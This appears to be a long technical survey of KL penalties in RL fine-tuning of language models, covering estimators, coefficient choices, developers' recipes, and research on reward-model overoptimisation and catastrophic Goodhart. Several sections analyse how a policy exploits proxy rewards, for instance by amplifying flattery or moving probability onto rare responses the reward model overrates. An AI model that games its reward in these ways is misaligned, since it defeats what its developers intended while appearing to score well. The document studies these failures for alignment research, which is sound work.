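Suppose one token has become five times as likely as it was in the reference model, and another 500 times as likely. The k2 penalty pulls the second token back toward the reference about four times as strongly as the first. The pull from k3 in the loss can never exceed 1, so it is barely stronger for extreme drift than for mild drift.

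The policy has almost stopped using the third token and samples it only once in 1,000 times. When it does, k3 in the loss gives an enormous pull back. Weighted by that frequency, the pull is about 0.5, against 0.006 for k2. So k3 in the loss only weakly resists new habits but resists the disappearance of old ones much more strongly, through rare, large updates. Liu and colleagues warn that such updates can destabilise training.

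Putting k3 in the reward is the worst option. Because k3 is never negative, the penalty lowers the reward for the third token too, which discourages a token the policy already uses too little.

Pulling on the forward KL also changes the target. Tang and Munos give the best policy under a forward-KL penalty as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards still keep their relative probabilities, so the main guarantee of the previous section survives the change of direction. The balance between success and failure differs, though. On the problem that the reference model solves 20% of the time, β = 0.2 gives a success rate of 85%, compared with 97% under the reverse KL. Plain-word explanations fall to 58% of responses instead of 51%.

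### Whole responses and stale samples

The analysis so far treats the response as a single choice, but real code usually applies the estimators token by token. This creates another difference between putting the penalty in the loss and putting it in the reward, because an early token affects which tokens come later. Suppose that the policy begins an answer in French slightly more often than the reference model does, and that its French then differs sharply from the reference model's French. A penalty in the loss, computed separately at each token, does not penalise the opening word for the divergence that follows. With k1 in the reward, the total includes the later tokens, so the opening word is penalised for that divergence too.

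Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss equals k1 in the reward, but only for the response as a whole. Applied token by token, k2 gives only part of the gradient. Tang and Munos point out that the token-level version of k3 does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Therefore, no formula for the optimum and no guarantee about equal-reward responses applies exactly to GRPO as people run it.

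The results also assume that the samples come from the current policy. In large runs they often come from a slightly older version, and the code should then reweight each sample to correct for this. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this correction. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights each variant needs. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), k2's gradient is also biased on stale samples, though generally less than those of k1 and k3. The paper also describes a hybrid that reports k3's value and trains on k2's gradient.

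### Does the choice matter in experiments?

The choice of KL gradient may matter little when the policy stays close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and the k3 gradient produced similar reward at each level of KL, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policy and reference model are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy started far from its target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 made little progress. Versions of the gradient that counted the effect on later tokens reduced it even faster.

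*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests the placements more broadly, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL | Stable, with the higher scores |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Unstable at two of four settings for Qwen and three of four for Llama |
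| k3 in loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable, with lower scores |
| k3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every setting |

Qwen performed about as well with k1 in the loss as with no penalty, as the theory predicts, except in runs that k1 destabilised. With four updates per batch of samples instead of one, training with k1 in the loss collapsed at every β.

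At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. A further experiment put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. Even k3 worked better this way than in the loss alone.

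These comparisons hold β fixed, but the amount of drift still varies. The Qwen models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL, and the study found that stronger penalties lowered scores. Some of k3's disadvantage may therefore come from restraining the policy more in ways that affected those scores. *A Comedy of Estimators* leaves the cause open. The science questions measure retained knowledge, so they can't show which placement better preserves tone or caution.

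### Choosing β

Early RLHF did not fix β in advance. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, recounts, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL in 2019 and let a controller adjust the coefficient:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller caps this at 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the KL stays too high, β doubles after about 35 adjustments. This brings runs with different random seeds to about the same KL, so researchers can compare them fairly. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, and the widely used TRL library has deleted its controller.

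A fixed β is hard to carry over from one recipe to another because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which multiplies them by 2 on a problem the policy solves half the time and by about 10 on one it solves 1% of the time. When the penalty is in the loss, GRPO doesn't rescale it, so the same β is about five times weaker relative to the original reward on the harder problem.

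### The cost in reward

At the exact optimum, a small penalty reduces expected reward very little. With a 0/1 reward, if the reference model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, the formula for π* gives a success rate of 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. If the reference model solves the problem 20% of the time, the success rate is above 99.9% at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 0.3.

Measured losses in reward look larger than the shift in the optimum would explain. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, raising β lowered scores throughout the range, including from 0.05 to 0.1, where the optimum hardly moves except on problems that the model almost never solves. The runs lasted 250 steps, so the penalty may have slowed the policy's progress towards an optimum that it never reached. If so, a longer run could recover part of the lost reward. Noise in the estimated penalty may also contribute to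 the loss.

Lambert reports the same trade-off from TMax, his team's 2026 recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0.

Tang and Munos found that a larger β made training more efficient in terms of KL, with the policy reaching the same training reward while staying closer to the reference model. Whether the extra reward from moving further away is worth having depends on how good the reward function is, which the next section discusses.

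### The case for dropping the penalty

In 2025 Yu and colleagues published DAPO, an open recipe for training reasoning models without a KL penalty. They argued that a model learning to write long chains of thought (the reasoning text before an answer) has to move far from its starting point, which the penalty hinders. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory that the reference model occupies. Other developers have since dropped it too.

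Lambert adds that automatically checked answers are much harder to exploit than a reward model's scores, so there is less need for a KL penalty. He also argues that when models use tools over many turns, the main danger is now that the policy drifts away from the slightly older copy that generated its samples, which tends to make training fail. Recent recipes limit that gap instead of the distance from the starting model.

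These arguments cover reward and stability, but not behaviour that the reward doesn't score. Without the penalty, no term in the objective pulls that behaviour back towards the reference model.

### Keeping the penalty and moving the reference

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends a small penalty. It accepts that removing the penalty is often justified for base models without fine-tuning. But the NVIDIA team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write coherent reasoning, and found that a penalty with β = 0.0001 helped keep training stable and the answers varied. The run covered about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and used roughly 16,000 GPU-hours.

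As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. To counter this, the team reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages when progress stalled or validation scores fell. Scores fell at the end of the first stage, and a reset with otherwise unchanged settings allowed them to rise again.

That is decent evidence that resets restart learning, though it can't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimizer. The final gains, including 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, are weaker evidence about resets because the team also changed the data, the reward and the permitted response length during training.

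Such a penalty can fail to hold unrewarded behaviour in place. During the third stage, it did not prevent responses from suddenly becoming much longer when the model began to repeat its answers without stopping. The team fixed this by lowering the reward for responses that failed to end properly, which made ending properly a rewarded behaviour.

A penalty can also keep training stable when the samples are stale. *A Comedy of Estimators* includes runs in which the samples could lag well behind the policy. These runs became unstable without a penalty, but a penalty with β = 0.005 kept them stable, with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

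### What a reset gives up

After a reset, the penalty pulls the policy towards a recent copy of itself instead of the original model. The penalty then preserves any drift that occurred before the reset.

The formula for π* shows the effect even when everything goes perfectly. Suppose each stage reaches its exact optimum with the same reward and the same β, and the result becomes the next reference. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by e^{r/β} again, so after n stages

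π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^{n r(y)/β}

This is the optimum for a single run with coefficient β/n. Five stages at β = 1 therefore reach the same optimum as one stage at β = 0.2. In the example from the previous section, plain-word explanations would fall from 90% of responses to 51%, even though the penalty used in each stage would have stopped the fall at 80% if the reference had stayed fixed.

Responses with equal rewards would still keep their original proportions in this ideal case. But real stages end with errors, and a reset makes them permanent. The weak pull described earlier kept random drift in average response length to about 3.5 tokens. If eight stages each add an independent error of that size, the typical displacement is about 10 tokens, and further resets increase it. If one stage eliminates a rare caveat, later reference models won't contain it either.

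A reset also makes the KL chart misleading, since the measured divergence returns to zero while the distance from the original model stays the same. A developer can avoid this by also measuring the KL from the original model, even if training uses only the newer reference.

### A constraint that follows the policy

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pull towards a fixed distribution. The policy writes a response, and a prompt instructs the reference model to copy it word for word if it is correct and otherwise to repair it with as few changes as possible. An extra training term makes the policy more likely to write the repaired version, but it applies only when that version earns a higher reward than the original.

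They compared the refiner with PPO, with and without a KL penalty, by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and on programming problems. With the KL penalty, the reward levelled off. Without it, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, the reward kept rising, and so did the KL divergence from the original model.

The design of the comparison somewhat favours the refiner. Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until training with the ordinary penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the KL coefficient to restore stability and gave the refiner the same settings. This makes sense because they wanted to test what happens when a policy has to change a lot, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty would do as badly at an ordinary learning rate.

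They also added the refiner to DAPO and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. The average score on four programming tests was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% with the refiner. Their headline gain of 30.8% is relative to the untrained model. The refiner's gain over DAPO alone is about 13%, and it took 48% more training time than DAPO. Their settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO baseline, but standard DAPO has no KL penalty, so the refiner may have beaten a weakened version of DAPO.

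For unrewarded behaviour, the more serious limitation is that the filter counts a repair only if it raises the reward. If the policy solves the problem in a curt tone or a mixture of two languages, the refiner has no errors to fix, so the constraint has no effect. The method therefore protects the policy's competence at the task but doesn't stop its other behaviour from drifting.

### What developers use

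Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still penalise KL divergence from a reference model as of 2026. However, his lecture describes open developers of reasoning models and agents moving away from this penalty.

| Recipe or library | Penalty towards a reference model | β |
|---|---|---|
| open-instruct, a public training library | In the loss | 0.05 |
| NVIDIA's prolonged training (2025) | Yes, with resets | 0.0001 |
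| OLMo-2-7B, a public GRPO run | None, though the run logs the KL | 0 |
| TMax (2026) | None | 0 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None | 0 |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference model | 0 |

Among runs that keep a KL penalty, the coefficients vary by a factor of 500, and the published details can be ambiguous. *Scaling Up RL* gives the formula for k3, whereas Liu and colleagues say that ProRL, a closely related NVIDIA project, used k2. The two estimators pull very differently on a token that has become 500 times as likely, as the table of pulls above shows.

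GLM-5's developers say they removed the penalty to speed up improvement under RL. Outsiders have no comparable information about closed models. OpenAI described a penalty in the reward for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, but Lambert lists no coefficient for any current closed model. InstructGPT's recipe is weak evidence about current closed models, given how much open developers have changed their own recipes since then. Without knowing β, the estimator, where it is applied and whether the reference was ever reset, outsiders can't tell how strongly training holds a closed model to its earlier behaviour, or to which earlier version.

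## Does a KL penalty prevent overoptimisation or only delay it?

A reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and it overrates some responses. A policy that trains against it for long enough tends to produce more of them. In overoptimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward, a better measure of what the developers wanted, falls. Developers use KL penalties partly to prevent this, because a reward model is most reliable on responses like the ones it was trained on.

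The formula for π* shows that preserving unrewarded behaviour is a different problem from preventing overoptimisation. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses flatter the user, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any response that does. If flattery is otherwise unrelated to the score, the odds of flattery under π* are e^{0.5/β} times those under the reference model. Its share becomes 1.6% at β = 1 and 60% at β = 0.1. If the reward model added nothing for flattery, the share would stay at 1% at every β. A penalty could therefore fail to stop overoptimisation and still preserve behaviour that the reward ignores, because there it has no reward to counteract.

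### A synthetic judge

Measuring gold reward with people takes many comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This gold model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

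They optimised against the proxy either by RL with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n responses the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it shifts the distribution of responses by a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, and R for the gain in gold reward, they fitted these curves:

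best-of-n: R(d) = d (α_bon − β_bon d)

RL: R(d) = d (α_RL − β_RL ln d)

The constants depend on the proxy, and neither β_bon nor β_RL is the penalty coefficient β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. They chose the RL formula after seeing all the RL data, and they acknowledge that it must fail near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

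### Where gold reward peaks

R peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n this means α_bon − 2β_bon d = 0, and for RL it means α_RL − β_RL ln d − β_RL = 0. Solving each equation for d and substituting the result into R gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α_bon / (2β_bon) | e^{α_RL/β_RL − 1} |
| Gain at the peak | α_bon² / (4β_bon) | β_RL e^{α_RL/β_RL − 1} |
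| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The RL peak is very sensitive to the ratio of the two constants. With invented values of α_RL = 1 and β_RL = 0.4, gold reward peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. Lowering β_RL to 1/3 moves the peak to 55 nats and raises the gain to 2.5. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a lower β_RL and almost the same α_RL, so improving the reward model postponed the decline and raised the peak. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one.

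Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of every increase in proxy reward is real, and the gold reward never stops rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. (Heavy-tailed errors could also break the rule about noise.)

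Fresh comparisons should help with this kind of error. Gao and colleagues consider training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and assume the constants stay the same and the distances add up. The gain becomes d (α_RL − β_RL ln(d/k)), which peaks at k times the height and k times the d as with a single round. They did not test this formula, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

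### A penalised run and a stopped run

Nearly all of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalised policies reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL than unpenalised ones, but their gold reward at that KL was not measurably better. The penalty's effect on gold reward was much like that of stopping an unpenalised run early.

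A KL penalty can either prevent overoptimisation or only delay it, depending on its strength. With a strong penalty, the policy's KL levelled off during training. If it levels off before true reward peaks, the decline never happens, however long training continues. A weaker penalty lets the policy reach the peak later and then pass it. The penalty did not raise the peak in either case, and choosing the right coefficient, like choosing when to stop training, requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

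Gao and colleagues qualify this finding in several ways. They mostly used default PPO settings and had seen signs that the result could be particularly sensitive to them. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the growth of KL even without a penalty. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why. Their gold model can also differ from what people want, which the experiment can't detect. Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so they warn against extrapolating the curves to models that can.

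Lambert's textbook account, in *Over Optimization*, is instead that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. He cites no measurement for this, and Gao and colleagues found a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at a given KL with the penalty than without it. Their result should carry more weight until someone repeats the experiment with other settings, but one setup is weak evidence for a general rule.

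In an idealised case, penalising and stopping are exactly equivalent. Suppose each update multiplies every response's probability by e^{ηA(y)}, as in the simple model of training described earlier, and the advantage A is the reward minus its average. After T updates from the reference model,

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^{ηT r(y)}

Stopping after T updates with step size η gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηT). For instance, 500 updates with η = 0.01 give the same policy as training to the optimum with β = 0.2, so every unrewarded property is also the same.

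The penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL, so real training must depart from this ideal. One possible reason is that some changes to a policy increase its KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, as Gao and colleagues point out. A penalty discourages such changes, while stopping early only limits the time they have to build up. In the earlier illustration of random drift in response length, the typical displacement after 400 updates is 10 tokens without a penalty and about 3.5 with a weak pull.

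If this explanation is right, a penalised policy would preserve unrewarded properties better than an early-stopped policy with the same KL, even though its gold reward is no higher. Gao and colleagues did not measure such properties. Their early-stopping result is good evidence about gold reward in one setup, but it does not show whether the penalty is useful for other reasons.

### When the penalty is part of the loss

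Direct alignment algorithms train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for π* so that the policy defines a reward, β ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant. Training raises this implied reward for the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. The coefficient β comes from the KL penalty and plays the same role in DPO.

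Building the penalty in this way did not prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. The gold measure was the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to ones written by people.

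For all three losses, this win rate first rose with KL and then fell. Runs that allowed a large KL often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse. The chosen β did not prevent this decline, but stopping early would have helped. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered, because in a direct method the policy also takes the place of the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

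The RL curve that Gao and colleagues proposed fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, Rafailov and colleagues report that a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall, but we can't tell from them which of the two formulas is right.

Part of the problem may be specific to direct methods. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which the first response beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. If the reference model gives the first two responses equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss, even one that almost always writes the third response, which appears in neither comparison. The KL-penalised RL objective has only one best policy and is evaluated on the policy's own responses,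 so it would penalise this shift. The failure of a direct method is therefore weaker evidence against a KL penalty in RL than the similar curves suggest.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether length explained the decline. DPO exaggerates the length bias in human comparisons, so they added a length correction to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the win rate at each KL. At low KL, the corrected model had a lower plain win rate than the ordinary one but a higher length-adjusted win rate. The correction did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse, so the policy could still exploit other flaws in the reward after this known one was addressed.

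The same researchers also measured how well a response's length predicted the log-ratio ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)], which records how much training had changed that response's probability. Length predicted it better in small models and in models held close to the reference. They hypothesise that a policy with little room to change relies on simple features. A tight penalty may therefore reduce the total change while concentrating it on a surface habit such as length. However, the measurement gives length's share of the change, not the number of extra words, so length may still have drifted less under the tighter penalty. The comparisons also favoured longer responses, so length was not an unrewarded property here.

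### How much KL the data can support

If a penalty works mainly by choosing a stopping point, developers need to know where to stop. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates that point to M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. It concludes that the achievable gain in gold reward grows like √min(log M, K), where K is the KL budget, the amount of KL permitted from the reference model.

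Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. Under these assumptions, the gain in gold reward satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, σ√(2K), comes from the rarity of very good responses. Those at least z standard deviations above the average make up roughly e^{−z²/2} of what the reference model writes. A policy that writes only those responses has a KL of minus the logarithm of that share, or about z²/2 nats. A KL of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, so two nats allow two standard deviations and eight nats allow four. The limit applies even to a policy optimised directly against the exact gold reward. It also shows why the RL curve of Gao and colleagues can't be correct near d = 0, where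 the curve's gain per unit of d grows without limit while σ√(2K) stays proportional to d.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other responses, so the expected reward of each is the average. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and setting N to 2pM gives roughly the second limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the combined bound when K and the amount of relevant data are both large.

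Their practical rule is to let the KL budget K grow like log(pM), so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by only 2.3 nats. The policy leaves some of the available reward unused if the budget is smaller than this, and may exploit the proxy's errors if it is larger. Nobody can measure p, a stylised quantity, from a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting the first one.

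The theory explains better why gains level off than why they fall. In the construction that attains the bound, the proxy scores each response at its average gold reward given the comparisons. The expected proxy reward then equals the expected gold reward for any policy, so a larger KL budget never lowers the gold reward. On this argument, the gold reward falls because the proxy scores some responses higher than its data justify. A KL limit keeps the policy away from those responses but doesn't correct their scores. Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF, and he may be right about real reward models.

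To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights a large sample of responses by the formula for π*.

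For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N, four candidate formulas explained these shares of the variation in peak reward:

| Peak reward grows with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. The difference in fit was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the rule for setting K rests mostly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies by RL, which they leave to future work.

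A budget chosen by this rule gives little protection to unrewarded behaviour. If pM is 10,000, the rule allows about 9.2 nats, which is just enough to raise a behaviour's probability from one in 10,000 to 1. The amount of KL that is best for gold reward can therefore be far too much to preserve the policy's other behaviours.

### Penalties other than KL

KL may be the wrong penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, their term for the reference model. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This standard is more lenient than that of Gao and colleagues, because a policy's true reward can fall far below its peak and still be higher than the base policy's.

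They prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Let r be the correlation, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) [ proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between what the two policies do. A policy whose proxy improvement exceeds the last term is certain to beat the base policy. This condition is hard to meet because the proxy improvement can never exceed √χ². The policy must achieve 44% of that maximum when r = 0.9, and 87% when r = 0.5. The bound also does not cover a policy that does anything the base policy never does.

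The bound is a reason to penalise √χ² instead of KL. The chi-squared divergence increases with the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas KL increases only with its logarithm, so chi-squared is much more sensitive to increases in behaviour that used to be rare. Raising a behaviour's probability from 0.1% to 5% gives a KL of 0.15 nats, the same as raising it from 50% to 76%. The chi-squared divergence is 2.4 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

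Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare occupancy, meaning how often each policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. An ordinary KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation, but small differences in action can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded giving less insulin because it cost less. A policy that gave slightly less stayed close to the base policy in its actions, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

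They compared the penalties in five settings. These are median true rewards over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty, and higher is better:

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
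| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The new penalty did better in the first four settings, with a large gain in glucose control. Most of that gain came from comparing occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9 there. For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing responses, so the RLHF row tests only the switch from KL to chi-squared. The gain was 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Chi-squared varied less across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the result is modest evidence that it improves gold reward in language models. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more when language models train over many turns or with tools, which is now common, but they did not test that case.

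These results also don't contradict the early-stopping comparison. The unpenalised runs in the table continued into reward hacking, and the main comparison doesn't include an unpenalised run stopped at its best point. Gao and colleagues would also expect a penalised run to beat an unpenalised one that went on too long.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. They also found that the resulting policies still visited situations the base policy never reached, where the bound gives no protection. They attribute this to too little training of the network that estimates occupancy. Their method trains that network for longer and optimises against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation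 with the proxy. It achieved better worst-case rewards than the original method in their tests, but a developer still has to decide what correlation to assume.

For unrewarded behaviour, a chi-squared penalty keeps the main guarantee of the KL penalty, which is that responses with equal rewards keep their proportions at the optimum if each response counts as a single choice. However, the chi-squared optimum can set the probability of low-scoring responses to exactly zero, which the KL optimum never does. Chi-squared also protects rare habits no better than KL does, since the penalty for dropping a one-in-1,000 caveat is just as small.

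## Can a policy stay close to its reference and still do what the reference never would?

Two published arguments show that a policy can earn very high reward through unwanted behaviour while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. A small KL is therefore an unreliable sign that the policy still behaves much like its reference, though developers often read it that way. One argument depends on the reward having rare but enormous errors, and the other on the reference model's uncertainty about what a trustworthy person would do in a new situation.

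### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The KL penalty for a behaviour grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the reward grows faster than that as responses get rarer, a policy can always gain by shifting a little probability to even rarer responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the chance of scoring above t shrinks more slowly than e^{−at} for every a > 0.

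Suppose that P(R > t) = t⁻² for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now take a policy that copies the reference model but puts 1% of its responses above 10,000. This adds at least about 100 to the average reward, and in fact about 200, because responses above 10,000 average 20,000 under this distribution. The KL is

0.01 ln(0.01/10⁻⁸) + 0.99 ln(0.99/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.13 nats

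Even a cruder bound, which drops the second term and replaces 0.01/10⁻⁸ with 1/10⁻⁸, gives only 0.18. Moving less probability further out works better still:

| Threshold t | Reference responses above t | Policy responses above t | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 in 10⁸ | 1% | 200 | 0.13 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 10⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.01% | 20,000 | 0.0027 |

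Reward grows without limit while the KL goes to zero. No value of β can stop this, since the penalised reward has no maximum. This is the case mentioned earlier, where Z is infinite and the formula for π* does not apply.

If the reward has an exponential tail under the reference, P(R > t) = e^{−t}, a policy can't gain a large average reward while staying close to the reference. Putting 1% of responses above 10,000 would still add about 100 to the average reward, but it would also raise the KL divergence to about 100 nats. Far out in the tail, shifting probability this way adds about one unit of reward per nat. No policy within 0.13 nats of the reference could raise the average reward by more than about 0.6.

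Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error has a heavy tail and utility does not, a policy whose KL from the reference model approaches zero can earn unlimited proxy reward while its average utility returns to the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. "Catastrophic" is slightly misleading, because the theorem shows only that training achieves nothing useful, and 99.99% of responses in the last row of the table are still ordinary.

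The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. Ten million responses sampled from the reference model would have about a 10% chance of including even one above 10,000, so RL would have to reach such responses through less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing under a fixed β, in which case utility might grow too.

They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, as the adaptive controller described earlier does. They argue that once reward is large, a policy at its KL limit gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, and it may sacrifice quality to do so. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

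### When the tails are light

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in the penalty's favour. If utility and error are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper bound, then average utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reason is visible in the formula for π*. The weight splits into two factors, e^{V/β} for the utility V and e^{X/β} for the error X, and with independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. (The tails must be light enough for Z to stay finite at every β, as normal tails are.)

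The theorem's statement doesn't say that the error must be independent of utility, but Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that the result needs this and that real reward models probably violate it. An error that averages zero at every level of utility isn't enough. In their counterexample, utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for very high proxy reward then picks out middling responses with huge errors. They give the limit of average utility as 0, but it should be 1, because among those middling responses, the ones with higher utility are still more likely to reach a very high proxy reward. With either limit, utility stops growing.

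Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the responses with the largest errors also tend to have features people dislike, which would help explain the fall. If so, those experiments did not show catastrophic Goodhart, and a light-tailed reward does not guarantee that a KL penalty will work.

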